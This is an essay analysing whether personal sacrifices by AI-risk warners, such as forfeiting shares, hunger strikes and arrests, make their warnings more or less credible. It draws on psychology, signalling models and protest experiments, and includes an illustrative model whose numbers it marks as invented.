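# Personal sacrifice and the credibility of AI risk warners: when giving up more stops persuading

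## What AI risk warners have given up, and what credibility means

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, have in recent years backed their warnings with personal sacrifice, knowingly accepting hardships such as lost pay, a lost career, arrest or hunger for the cause. A sacrifice can persuade onlookers that the warner is sincere, but it can also persuade them that the warner is a zealot whose commitment no longer responds to evidence and whose opinion they can safely ignore. At some level of sacrifice, the second effect may outweigh the first. Nobody appears to have measured that turning point directly for AI warners, so most of the evidence comes from other movements and causes.

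On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and stopped eating. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He ended the fast after 30 days without a response from the company (Morgan, 2026). A year later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months and would have had to stay for six to keep any of his shares, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

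### The range of sacrifices

The sacrifices of AI risk warners, roughly from smallest to largest, are making a public statement, losing reputation, resigning, forgoing money, being arrested, fasting briefly, fasting for a long time and risking death.

Signing a statement is the smallest sacrifice. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publicly acknowledged that AI might pose an extinction risk, and went on building it. Risking one's reputation is a larger sacrifice, and Morgan attributes the AI safety movement's caution about street campaigning partly to a fear of not being taken seriously. Some people have resigned. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left with an open letter to his colleagues. Resigning doesn't always cost much money, though.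 Mills points out that people who left earlier, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably already owned their shares.

Reichstadter has also been arrested, and in early 2026 he was awaiting trial over protests at OpenAI's headquarters with Stop AI, a group he helped found. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, held one of the shorter fasts. He sat outside Google DeepMind's London offices in September 2025 and stopped within two weeks, after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. In November 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, began a fast outside Anthropic to demand an end to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. He was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) wrote about him in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

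A clear recent case of someone risking death comes from outside AI. Umer Khalid, a British prisoner awaiting trial over a Palestine Action protest at an air force base, ended a hunger strike in January 2026. In Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK*, he says the hospital had given him a choice between treatment and likely death within 24 hours.

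The number of days hunger strikers have gone without food is a poor measure of how much danger they are in. Khalid had gone 17 days, little more than half as long as Reichstadter, but he had also refused water for three days and has muscular dystrophy.

Comparing different kinds of sacrifice is even harder, because a month of hunger and a block of shares have no common measure. The same shares are also a bigger loss to some people than to others, and Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Ranking the costs by whether the warner can undo them changes the order again. Coxon can find another job but cannot get the Anthropic shares back. A hunger striker can eat at any time, but strikers in Khalid's campaign, one of whom fasted for 67 days, have described recovery as exceedingly difficult.

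A resigning researcher also makes the whole sacrifice at once, whereas a hunger striker's sacrifice grows each day, and the striker can set conditions for stopping. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender listed eight conditions, any one of which would end his strike. He also said it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go on for more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Onlookers may discount a fast as a tactic because it pressures its target as well as informing them, while giving up shares puts much less pressure on anyone.

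Some sacrifices also burden people who did not choose them. Reichstadter has two children, who would also suffer if he died or were imprisoned. Blocking a doorway inconveniences people who want to get through. Acts that mainly harm others are not sacrifices in the sense that matters here, whatever the person risks. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, risking a long prison term. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Onlookers who recoil from the attack are reacting to the harm, so their reaction does not show how they would see a person who harms only themselves.

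### Sincerity and judgement

Credibility has two parts. Sincerity is whether the warner believes what they say, and judgement is whether the belief is likely to be well founded. Suppose a man forfeits an expensive ticket because he dreamt that his flight would crash. The other passengers can tell that he means it, but his dream gives them no reason to think the plane is unsafe. Now suppose a mechanic who serviced the plane that morning gives up the same fare. Her lost fare shows only that she is serious, but the passengers have good reason to follow her because she was in a position to know the plane's condition.

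The evidence about Coxon divides in the same way. The shares bear on his sincerity, and he told Mills himself that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His resignation post also said, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was answering the suspicion that people at AI companies talk up the danger of their product to make it sound powerful.

Support for his judgement has to come from other evidence. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's experience and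 Hubinger's reply support his judgement much more than the shares do. However, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was largely forecasting what competition would lead to, and what he gave up doesn't show whether that forecast is right.

Press coverage tends to run the two parts together. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* concluded that each time someone gives up real money to say they are scared, other people find the warning a little harder to dismiss. That is reasonable for people who had dismissed the warning as dishonest, but those who already thought Coxon honest and mistaken should change their view little. The sacrifice still gives them some evidence that the warning is correct, because a person with a lot to lose has some reason to check a belief before acting on it. How much an observer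 can infer from that depends on the model of inference.

### Sympathy and support

Researchers often measure something close to credibility instead of credibility itself. Sympathy is the most obvious substitute, but a passer-by can pity a man who has fainted from hunger and still think his fears are absurd.

Support for the movement is easier to count. PauseAI took in 681 volunteer sign-ups in the week of Coxon's warning, up from about 100 per week earlier in the summer, according to a press report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. But many of those volunteers may have been worried already, and PauseAI was organising protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week, so the number doesn't show whether anyone who had doubted the warning came to believe it.

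Support for the cause, meaning agreement with what the warner demands, can also grow without any change in credibility. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic, told The San Francisco Standard she was concerned about jobs, data privacy and the environmental impact of data centres. A person could want AI development stopped on those grounds alone and never form a view on whether Reichstadter is right about extinction. So researchers who find that support rose or fell after a protest have not yet shown that credibility did the same.

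### What a zealot is

"Fanatic" is often just a term of abuse. In *Fanaticism and sacred values*, the philosopher Katsafanas recounts how abolitionists and defenders of slavery called each other fanatics. He thinks the word can still refer to something definite.

He starts from an account that he finds in Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant. For them a fanatic has an unwavering commitment to an ideal, refuses to submit it to rational criticism, and claims some non-rational sanction for it, typically a revelation. Katsafanas objects that peaceful and tolerant people can meet all three conditions. His examples are Pope Francis, who held that the revealed truths of faith were not negotiable and preached religious toleration, and an idealised Buddhist sage. He calls such a person a "true believer". To be a fanatic, on his account, takes four further things:

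- **Sacred values.** The person treats some value as inviolable and beyond question, and will not weigh it against anything else.
- **Fragility of the self.** The person needs to treat the value as sacred in order to hold together as a person.
- **Fragility of the value.** The person feels that the value itself loses standing when other people do not accept it.
- **Group identity.** The person identifies with a group whose members share the sacred value.

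People with all four are disposed to see outsiders as enemies, and Katsafanas locates the fanatic's intolerance and tendency to violence there.

The condition about fragile values is easy to misapply to campaigners. In Katsafanas's examples, a man who thinks that same-sex marriage makes traditional marriage less sacred meets the condition. A woman who wants others to share her concern for the environment because nobody can preserve it alone does not. AI warners who press everybody to accept the danger seem to me to be like the woman, because stopping a worldwide race takes a lot of agreement.

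Katsafanas describes typical fanatics as willing to give up even their lives, where most people would stop once the sacrifice became too great, but he does not make willingness to suffer one of his four conditions for fanaticism. Leaving it out seems right, because readiness for sacrifice goes with unwavering commitment, which a peaceful monk can have to a higher degree than a terrorist. Some philosophers do include self-sacrifice in the definition, but they also include contempt for other people's ideals and a refusal to think critically, and a hunger striker may show neither.

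Psychologists have studied why people are willing to suffer, and they find several causes. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) ran six studies asking Americans and Spaniards whether they would fight or die for their position on gun rights or abortion. Identity fusion, the sense that a cause has become one with oneself, predicted willingness better than holding the position as a sacred value or a moral conviction. In the first study, with 291 participants, the three predictors together accounted for only about 19 per cent of the variation in willingness, so we can know that someone would die for a cause and still know rather little about why. The studies relied on questionnaire answers and did not test whether people would act on them. They also did not measure whether fused people ignore evidence, though one might suspect it, since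 a person whose cause has become part of who they are has more to lose by changing their mind.

The true believer is the more relevant figure for credibility. Observers dismiss a warner's judgement because they think evidence can no longer change the warner's mind, and that can be true of a perfectly tolerant person. The conditions someone sets on their suffering may be more informative here than how much they suffer. Katsafanas's typical fanatic gives little thought to the harms involved or the chance of success, whereas Trazzi stopped when two doctors advised him to. A list of demands like Callender's is weaker evidence of an open mind, because it shows that a striker would stop in return for a concession, but not that new evidence about AI could change his view of the danger.

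Philosophers disagree about how damaging the label is even when it fits. Tanesini argues against Katsafanas that fanaticism is not necessarily a rational failing; she describes it as a wholehearted commitment to values that the person sees as under threat. Cassam, in *Extremism is a state of mind*, holds that neither an extreme ideology nor the use of violence is enough to make someone an extremist, because extremism is a mindset. If so, observers cannot infer it from an act such as a fast alone. Some campaigners have accepted the label. William Wilberforce said in 1816 that if feeling for the sufferings of others made a man a fanatic, he was an incurable one, and Cassam (2021), in *Fanaticism*, examines attempts to rehabilitate the idea by appealing to anti-slavery campaigners like him. Martin Luther King similarly distinguished extremists for justice from extremists for injustice. *What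 is extremism?* (Cassam, 2024) discusses that passage.

These precedents help AI warners less than they might hope. An abolitionist could refuse to reconsider whether slavery was wrong without losing credibility. But the warning about AI is largely a claim about how likely something is, and people should revise such estimates as the evidence changes, so refusing to reconsider is a problem for an AI warner.

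### Adding nothing, or taking away

People who say that a protester has gone too far may mean that beyond some point more sacrifice stops adding credibility, or that it reduces credibility. The first can happen simply because onlookers no longer doubt the protester's sincerity. Someone who was sure on the tenth day of a hunger strike that the striker was sincere has little more to learn by the twentieth. The second happens only if onlookers come to trust the protester's judgement less, by enough to outweigh any added confidence in the protester's sincerity.

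Whether credibility levels off or falls as the sacrifice grows matters to a hunger striker deciding whether to continue. If it levels off, a longer fast harms the striker but doesn't weaken their argument, and it may still bring press coverage. If it falls, a longer fast also makes their warning less credible.

The two claims also need different evidence. To find the turning point, researchers need to compare at least three levels of sacrifice. Comparing a large sacrifice with none is not enough, because a warner who fasts for 30 days might be more credible than one who gives up nothing but less credible than one who fasts for five. Finding no difference between two high levels is some evidence of levelling off, but a sample too small to detect a difference would give the same result. The average can also stay flat because the extra suffering convinces some onlookers and repels others.

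## Theory: what an observer can infer from a sacrifice

Someone who sees a researcher give up a fortune, or a stranger go on hunger strike, has to infer why they did it. Psychologists have studied how people make such inferences, and political scientists have modelled what a rational observer should conclude from protest that requires sacrifice. Together, their work explains why sacrifice makes a warner look sincere and why a larger sacrifice can be less convincing than a smaller one.

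### Why cost suggests strong belief

The psychologist Harold Kelley described the augmentation principle in 1971. When a person acts despite a visible obstacle, an observer concludes that whatever favoured the act must have been powerful. For example, someone who sees a man walk to a shop through a snowstorm will infer that he wants something there more badly than if he had walked in sunshine. Kelley also described a discounting principle, by which an observer gives each cause less credit when an act has several plausible causes.

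An AI company employee who praises the company's safety work has at least two plausible reasons for it, honest admiration and a salary, so listeners discount the praise. An employee who forfeits shares to criticise the company has acted against a financial interest, so listeners infer strong conviction.

However, the augmentation principle lets an observer infer only that something strong drove the sacrifice, not what it was. A researcher might resign because of alarming evidence, long devotion to a cause, or a miserable job. Losing the shares strengthens whichever explanation the observer already favoured. Someone who thinks the researcher is well informed will infer that the evidence is very alarming, while someone who suspects fanaticism will infer that the researcher is very fanatical. Both become more confident in their original explanation, so they disagree more than before.

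Klein (2011), in *The Augmentation Effect*, proposed that people also reason forwards, from a method's drawbacks to its effectiveness. On this view, they assume that a method with serious drawbacks must be especially good at its main purpose, since otherwise nobody would use it. Her experiments supported this, but they were about choosing medications. Patients comparing drugs have reason to think that a harsh one is on the market because it works, but passers-by have no similar reason to think that a harsh form of protest works, or that the belief behind it is true.

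### Reporting bias and knowledge bias

In 1978 the psychologists Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published an experiment that separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker. As Wood (1978) describes it in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. A rapid change risked financial trouble for the company, and a gradual one risked permanently polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environmental side.

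The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer and his audience. Some learned that he had worked with environmental interests, others that he had worked with industry. His listeners were either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer's past predicted his speech, participants thought him sincere but suspected that his background had distorted his view of the facts. The researchers called this **knowledge bias**. When the audience's wishes predicted the speech, participants judged him insincere and suspected **reporting bias**, meaning that he was not saying what he believed. Both suspicions made him less persuasive. He did better when he said something that his background or audience gave him no reason to say, because participants then had to look to the facts for an explanation.

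People who suspect reporting bias doubt a speaker's sincerity, while people who suspect knowledge bias doubt the speaker's judgement. A sacrifice such as Coxon's lost shares answers the doubt about sincerity quite well. But participants who distrusted the environmentalist lawyer already thought he was sincere, so more proof of his sincerity would not have won them over and might have made them trust him less. They distrusted him because they could predict from his commitments what he would say, and a long fast is an especially vivid display of commitment. If onlookers can predict a hunger striker's next statement about AI, whatever happens in the meantime, they will learn little from it.

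A warner avoids suspicion of knowledge bias when their background would lead observers to expect the opposite view, as when an industry lawyer argues for protecting a river. An engineer who has built a career on large AI models fits this description better than a full-time campaigner does. The advantage is smaller if the engineer joined the company because they already feared AI, since anyone who knows that will have expected the warning.

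The experiment applies only partly to AI warners. It varied a speaker's background and audience, and nobody in it sacrificed anything. The researchers also wrote the dispute so that participants started out neutral, but many people who hear about AI risk are not neutral. Wood noted that other experiments on the same theory had not always found the predicted effects, perhaps because participants had not formed clear expectations about the speaker.

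A sacrifice can also give a warner a new reason not to change position. A hunger striker who came to think the danger was exaggerated after 20 days of fasting in public would find it humiliating to say so. An observer therefore has some reason to give less weight to the striker's later assurances that the evidence still looks just as bad, but not to what the striker said before the fast.

### People who would protest whatever the facts

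The political scientist Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, asked what a political leader can learn from protests when some protesters would turn out regardless of what they know. In her model, each citizen has a little private information about how bad the current policy is and a settled preference for or against changing it. Protesting requires a sacrifice, and the leader can see how many people protest but not what any citizen knows.

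Moderates protest only if what they know is bad enough to justify the sacrifice, so the leader can learn from their turnout. Some extremists protest whatever they know, hoping to manipulate the leader's decision. Other people stay home whatever they know and leave the protesting to others. The leader can't infer what people in either of these last two groups know from whether they protest.

A rational leader allows for this by subtracting the protesters who would have come anyway. Suppose she expects 100 people to march against any policy. She then learns nothing from a crowd of 100. If 400 people march, she can infer that about 300 moderates know something bad enough to bring them out, even if she can't tell which marchers they are.

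Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, applied the reasoning to the 42 mass demonstrations held on Mondays in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others have already done and then act themselves. In her account, East Germans had private knowledge of how malign the regime was. The crowds made some of it public, which undermined the regime, and the demonstrations faded as there was less left to reveal.

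Lohmann's extremists have strong preferences about policy, but their beliefs about the facts may be accurate, so they are not quite zealots. An observer still learns nothing from either group's decision to act, because both would act in any case.

The model suggests that a lone hunger striker gives observers little evidence. Almost any large cause attracts a few people willing to suffer for it, so observers may have expected somebody to fast over AI whether or not the danger was real. A modest sacrifice by a few hundred moderates would be harder to dismiss. But Leipzig is an imperfect guide to AI protests, because each marcher there knew first-hand what life under the regime was like, whereas most people who march against AI know only what they have read. The model also compares larger and smaller crowds, and doesn't cover a protester's choice between a small sacrifice and a severe one.

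*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) uses a model of this type to study protests in which activists add noise to the turnout. It finds that costs can still help a policymaker learn from a protest, because taking part is more credible when it requires some sacrifice. If marching required none, people who were only slightly worried would march too, and turnout would be a weaker measure of how worried people were.

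How much an observer can infer from a sacrifice depends on how hard it was for the particular person who made it. According to the political scientist LaGina Gause's *Costly Protest and Minority Representation in the United States*, American legislators who want re-election respond to protest by representing groups with few resources more often than better-resourced groups. This fits the idea that the same march is a bigger sacrifice for people with less money and time to spare. But this is evidence about how legislators act, and they may respond without having changed their minds.

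### Suffering as a message

In *When Costs are Benefits*, the sociologist Biggs (2014) studied protesters who appear to want to suffer greatly. He calls this communicative suffering, in which a person accepts harm or hardship without imposing it on others, and the suffering is an essential part of the message. His examples come from the Indian campaign against British rule in the 1920s and 1930s and the American civil rights movement of the 1960s.

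Biggs contrasts this kind of sacrifice with coercion. Striking workers lose wages, but they would happily let a wealthy socialist reimburse them, because a strike works by hurting the employer. A hunger striker could not accept secret meals, because the protest depends on the striker's own suffering. Many protests combine sacrifice and coercion. In one of his examples, a woman in Bombay in 1930 tried to persuade a customer not to buy foreign cloth. When her arguments failed, she stabbed her own arm and bled on the cloth, and he gave it up. Red paint would have ruined the cloth and carried the same symbolism, but she would not have had to hurt herself.

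Biggs distinguishes between seeing voluntary sacrifice, in which a person chooses to suffer harm for a collective cause, and seeing unequal harm, in which a powerful party hurts someone who does not fight back. The two affect different audiences in different ways.

For people who already support the movement, voluntary sacrifice shows that its leaders are not opportunists. Opportunists would join only if they personally gained more than they gave up, so leaders who give up more than they gain probably have another motive. Gandhi's first political fast, in 1918, followed a complaint from locked-out textile workers about him and another leader: "They come and go in their car, they eat elegant food". The next day he gave up food and car travel. Martin Luther King, by contrast, announced in Albany, Georgia, in 1961 that he would spend Christmas in jail, then posted bond two days later because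 of concessions that the mayor promptly denied making. A black reporter from Georgia imagined local people saying that their leaders got them into trouble and then ran off.

Biggs gives most weight to unequal harm for people outside the movement, because it reveals information. White Northerners in 1960 could not easily tell how badly segregation hurt black Southerners, since each side had its arguments and claims are easy to make. When protesters accepted beatings and months in jail for trying to buy lunch, they gave credible evidence of how much the deprivation mattered to them.

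That inference transfers badly to AI. The civil rights protesters suffered to show how an existing injustice affected them, which they knew better than anyone. AI warners suffer to draw attention to a future event that nobody has experienced. Their willingness to suffer shows how much they fear the event, but it is much weaker evidence that the event is likely. Hunger strikers outside an AI company also usually lack an opponent who visibly harms them, so their protest consists almost entirely of voluntary sacrifice. Biggs describes such sacrifice as making protesters look courageous and worthy to outsiders. He thinks this matters where a regime justifies itself by claiming that the people it oppresses are inferior. AI companies don't dismiss their critics on those grounds, so the protesters have no such claim to rebut by showing courage.

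Protesters can also lose control of the message when their suffering depends on someone else. The philosopher Lai argues that civil disobedience works mainly because it is a costly signal, and that it is costly mainly because the state punishes it. A state that declined to punish justified disobedience would therefore weaken it. Officials in Albany seem to have understood this. The police chief avoided violence, and when King later chose 45 days in jail over a fine of 178 dollars, the mayor secretly arranged for someone to pay. A company can't remove the hardship of a hunger strike this way, which may be part of why hunger strikes appeal to people whom the company is ignoring.

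### A worked example

A small model can show how the value of a sacrifice rises and then falls. Its numbers are all invented to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them for AI warners.

An observer wants to know whether the evidence of catastrophic danger is strong or weak, and learns that a particular person has acted on a belief in the danger. The person may be evidence-led, and so more likely to act when the evidence is strong, or may be a zealot who is equally likely to act either way. The model has four quantities:

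- **z** is the share of zealots among the people who might act.
- **a** is the share of evidence-led people who act when their evidence is strong.
- **b** is the share of evidence-led people who act when their evidence is weak.
- **k** is the share of zealots who act, whatever the evidence.

The likelihood ratio, LR, is the chance of the act if the evidence is strong divided by the chance of it if the evidence is weak:

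LR = [(1 − z)a + zk] / [(1 − z)b + zk]

An LR of 1 leaves the odds that the evidence is strong unchanged, and an LR of 2 doubles them. Suppose 2 per cent of people are zealots, and a costly resignation has a = 0.20, b = 0.01 and k = 0.8. The numerator is 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.212, and the denominator is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.0258, so the LR is about 8.2. If the observer began with a 30 per cent belief that the evidence was strong, the odds were 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 8.2 gives about 3.5 to 1, or 78 per cent.

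| Act | a | b | k | LR | Belief that the evidence is strong, starting from 30% | Chance that the actor is a zealot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.95 | 46% | 4% |
| Costly resignation | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 78% | 20% |
| Long fast | 0.005 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 44% | 80% |

The resignation is far more convincing than the statement because it deters people with weak evidence much more than people with strong evidence. From the statement to the resignation, the share of evidence-led people who act falls by a factor of 4 among those with strong evidence and by a factor of 40 among those with weak evidence. Almost nobody with weak evidence resigns, so the long fast mainly deters people with strong evidence. The share of them who act falls by another factor of 40, while the share of zealots who act falls by a factor of less than 3. Zealots therefore make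 up 80 per cent of the people who fast, although they are only 2 per cent of the population.

Once nobody acts on weak evidence, b is zero and the formula simplifies to LR = 1 + (1 − z)a / zk. A larger sacrifice then raises credibility only if it deters proportionally more zealots than evidence-led people. If it deters both in the same proportion, credibility stays the same, and if it deters proportionally more evidence-led people, credibility falls.

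Even the long fast raises the observer's belief, from 30 to 44 per cent. The top line of the formula exceeds the bottom line by (1 − z)(a − b), which is positive as long as some people are evidence-led and those people act more often on strong evidence than on weak. So in this model, a sacrifice never leaves the warning less believable than it was before the observer heard of the warner.

A larger sacrifice can undo the effect of an earlier, smaller one. Suppose an observer's belief rises to 78 per cent after a researcher resigns, and the observer then learns that the same researcher has started a long fast. If everybody who fasts would also have resigned, the two acts together provide no more evidence than the fast alone, so the observer's belief drops to 44 per cent and the researcher loses most of the credibility gained by resigning.

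Belief can fall below the original 30 per cent only if the model includes a further assumption. For instance, zealots might fast more often when the evidence is weak, because they have no better way to win the argument. If 60 per cent of them fasted when the evidence was weak and 30 per cent when it was strong, the LR would be 0.91 and belief would fall to 28 per cent. But it is hard to see why people who ignore evidence would behave like that. More plausibly, onlookers find the striker disturbing and stop listening to the arguments, a possibility that experiments would have to test.

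The most convincing level of sacrifice also depends on how common the observer thinks zealots are. Keeping everything else the same gives these likelihood ratios:

| Observer's estimate of the share of zealots | Public statement | Costly resignation | Long fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.0 | 19 | 34 |
| 1 in 50 | 1.95 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.02 |

An observer who thinks zealots are very rare finds the long fast most convincing. One who thinks half of AI warners are zealots learns slightly more from a signed statement than from a resignation, and almost nothing from the long fast. A campaign that addresses both observers therefore has no single best level of sacrifice.

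When some of the evidence is confidential, such as the results of a company's unpublished tests, an observer can learn more from an insider's sacrifice than from an outsider's. A researcher who has seen the results will act differently depending on what they show. An outsider can respond only to hints, so the outsider's chance of acting depends less on the truth. If b for the long fast rises from 0 to 0.003 while a stays at 0.005, the LR falls from 1.8 to 1.2 and the observer ends at 34 per cent instead of 44. If the outsider had no hints, a and b would be equal and the observer would learn nothing about the confidential results from the fast. The fast might still suggest that a person with a lot at stake had studied the public evidence and found it frightening, but the observer can read that evidence too.

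The calculation also assumes that the observer had this person in mind before learning what they did. People usually hear about a warner because the warner did something newsworthy, and in that case it matters how many people acted. Under the invented figures, about 212 of 1,000 people who might act would resign if the evidence is strong, and 26 if it is weak. An observer would expect news of a resignation either way, and one who could see that the other 999 had stayed would have grounds to doubt the warning. For long fasts the expected numbers are about 11 and 6, so even an observer who knew the exact count would still learn little about the strength of the evidence.

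### Whether a great danger makes extreme sacrifice reasonable

A hunger striker could object that calling the fast irrational begs the question, because it assumes that the danger is small. If AI might kill everyone, a month without food is a small sacrifice for a chance of preventing it. With about eight billion people alive, a fast that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 80 lives on average.

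Some psychological research supports the objection. Klein argues that people call a behaviour extreme when it damages goals they value. Joining a cult looks extreme to outsiders, who value the ordinary social life that members give up, but normal to other members, who don't value it much. In her medication experiments, participants who were more committed to curing an illness saw a drug that damaged other goals as less extreme, and participants whom she had prompted to think about those goals saw it as more extreme. Onlookers who think about a striker's health and family, and not about extinction, may judge the strike extreme for a similar reason.

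Biggs finds the same dependence in political protest. Observers are more likely to recognise a sacrifice as voluntary if they identify with the protester or think the cause legitimate. Others accuse hunger strikers of eating in secret, or attribute self-immolation to mental derangement or manipulation by an organisation. People may therefore explain a position by its holder's mental state, which psychologists call psychologization, because they already reject the cause.

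In the model, the objection is that the observer has set *a* too low. If strong evidence would lead 5 per cent of evidence-led people to fast, instead of 0.5 per cent, the likelihood ratio of a long fast rises from 1.8 to 9.2. This is higher than the ratio for the resignation, and it raises the observer's probability to 80 per cent. The objection could therefore change the result completely if the higher figure were right.

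An observer can defend the lower figure without assuming that the danger is small, however, because *a* already describes how people behave when the evidence is strong. One rough check is to look at well-informed people who say they accept the danger, such as Hubinger and the heads of the three leading AI companies. Very few of them have stopped eating. They may think a fast would achieve nothing, or they may lack the nerve, but either way fasting is rare among people who believe the warning.

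The size of the danger also isn't enough to make a fast reasonable, because the fast has to reduce the danger. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and still think that sitting hungry outside an office will not change it at all. The calculation above depends entirely on the fast having a one-in-a-hundred-million effect, and nothing supports that figure. Anyone who believes in a large enough catastrophe, even one seen in a dream, could use the same defence. The objection can show that a striker is acting sensibly given a belief, but it doesn't support the belief itself.

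An observer can easily argue in a circle by deciding that someone is a zealot only because they fasted, then ignoring the fast because a zealot did it. The 80 per cent in the first table depends on assumptions about how many zealots there are and how they behave, and the observer needs some basis for these besides disapproval of fasting. Information about the individual is a better basis, such as whether a striker has publicly revised a forecast when new results came in, or named in advance a finding that would end the fast. If such a record lowered the observer's estimate of the chance that this person is a zealot from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,000, the same long fast would raise the observer's belief to 94 per cent instead of 44.

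## Experiments on extreme protest and public support

The models of inference do not cover onlookers who find a protest so annoying or disturbing that they stop listening. Social psychologists have tested for something like this by giving people news stories about protesters who block roads, damage property or attack people, then asking what they think of the protesters and the cause. The results therefore apply quite directly to activists who chain doors shut at AI companies, but much less directly to hunger strikers.

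### The activist's dilemma

A group of protesters once blocked Matthew Feinberg's path as he walked across the University of California, Berkeley, campus. He supported their cause but struggled to sympathise with them afterwards, Stanford Social Innovation Review reports. Feinberg, now a social psychologist at the University of Toronto, went on to study whether other people react the same way.

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) describe six experiments, three of which they preregistered by recording their plans before collecting the data. They call a protest action extreme if observers see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Dolan (2020) in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The researchers recruited people from across the United States through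 Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

Participants learned about a movement that used either milder or more extreme tactics. The movements included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, and opposition to Donald Trump and to abortion. The extreme tactics included inflammatory rhetoric, vandalism and blocking highways. In one experiment, anti-abortion activists blocked the entrance to a clinic. In another, according to an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business, anti-Trump protesters caused a traffic jam to stop carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. Participants then said how much they identified with the movement, how much they supported it and whether they would join it at a future event.

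In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its tactics were more extreme. Their own politics made little difference. Conservatives supported the anti-abortion activists less after reading about the blocked clinic, and liberals supported the anti-Trump protesters less after reading about the traffic jam. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme anti-Trump protest made people more willing to support Trump.

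In five of the six experiments, participants also supported the movement's central cause less. This result is more worrying for anyone trying to warn the public, because people who disliked the protest moved away from the protesters' position even though a blocked highway is not evidence about how farms treat animals. But they may have withdrawn support because they didn't want to be on the same side as the activists, without changing any belief about the facts.

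The business school's article suggests that one extreme protest is unlikely to change public opinion on a long-debated issue such as abortion. Most people have thought far less about whether AI could cause human extinction, so their views may be easier to move in either direction.

In a pilot study, the researchers surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. These activists thought such action would increase popular support. The researchers' explanation is that people who are deeply invested in a cause assume the public feels nearly as strongly about it. If so, hunger strikers are probably poor judges of how a passer-by sees their fast.

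### How disapproval becomes lost support

Feinberg and his colleagues propose four steps that lead from an extreme protest to a loss of support. Suppose a woman reads that activists blocked a highway.

1. She judges the action immoral, because it harmed drivers or took away their freedom to travel.
2. Having judged it immoral, she feels less emotional connection with the activists.
3. She then identifies with them less, meaning that she has less sense of being like them or belonging with them.
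4. She supports the movement less, because people are more willing to do things for a group that they feel part of.

The researchers found weaker identification in all six experiments. In the last three, they tested the whole chain using serial mediation analysis, which estimates how much the extreme tactic raised judgements of immorality, how well those judgements predicted weaker emotional connection, and so on. Multiplying these estimates gives the loss of support through this route, which would be zero if any link were zero. Effects through a chain this long tend to be modest. For example, if each of the four links had a strength of 0.6 (an invented figure), the product would be about 0.13.

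The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about different tactics, so they can be confident that the tactic caused the loss of support. They did not randomly assign anyone to feel moral disapproval or a lack of emotional connection, so the order of the steps between tactic and support is partly an assumption, which is a well-known weakness of this method. Some participants may have turned against the movement first and then called its tactics immoral to justify the feeling, which would produce similar correlations.

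None of the steps depends on whether people think the movement has its facts right. Someone who thinks blocking a highway is immoral can still believe everything the protesters claim. So the chain explains how protesters lose supporters, but it does little to explain how a warner might come to seem to have poor judgement.

### Violence and unreasonableness

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers and the sociologist Brent Simpson comes closer to measuring that. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018) gave 800 people one of four versions of a newspaper article about white nationalists protesting the removal of Confederate monuments and anti-racists who came to oppose them. The article drew on real confrontations in Charlottesville and Berkeley in 2017, but some details were made up. Neither group was violent in one version, and one or both were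 in the others. According to Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018), the anti-racists in one version used pepper spray, and one of them punched and kicked a man on the ground who was trying to shield his face.

When only the anti-racists were violent, participants thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. Participants also supported the white nationalists more.

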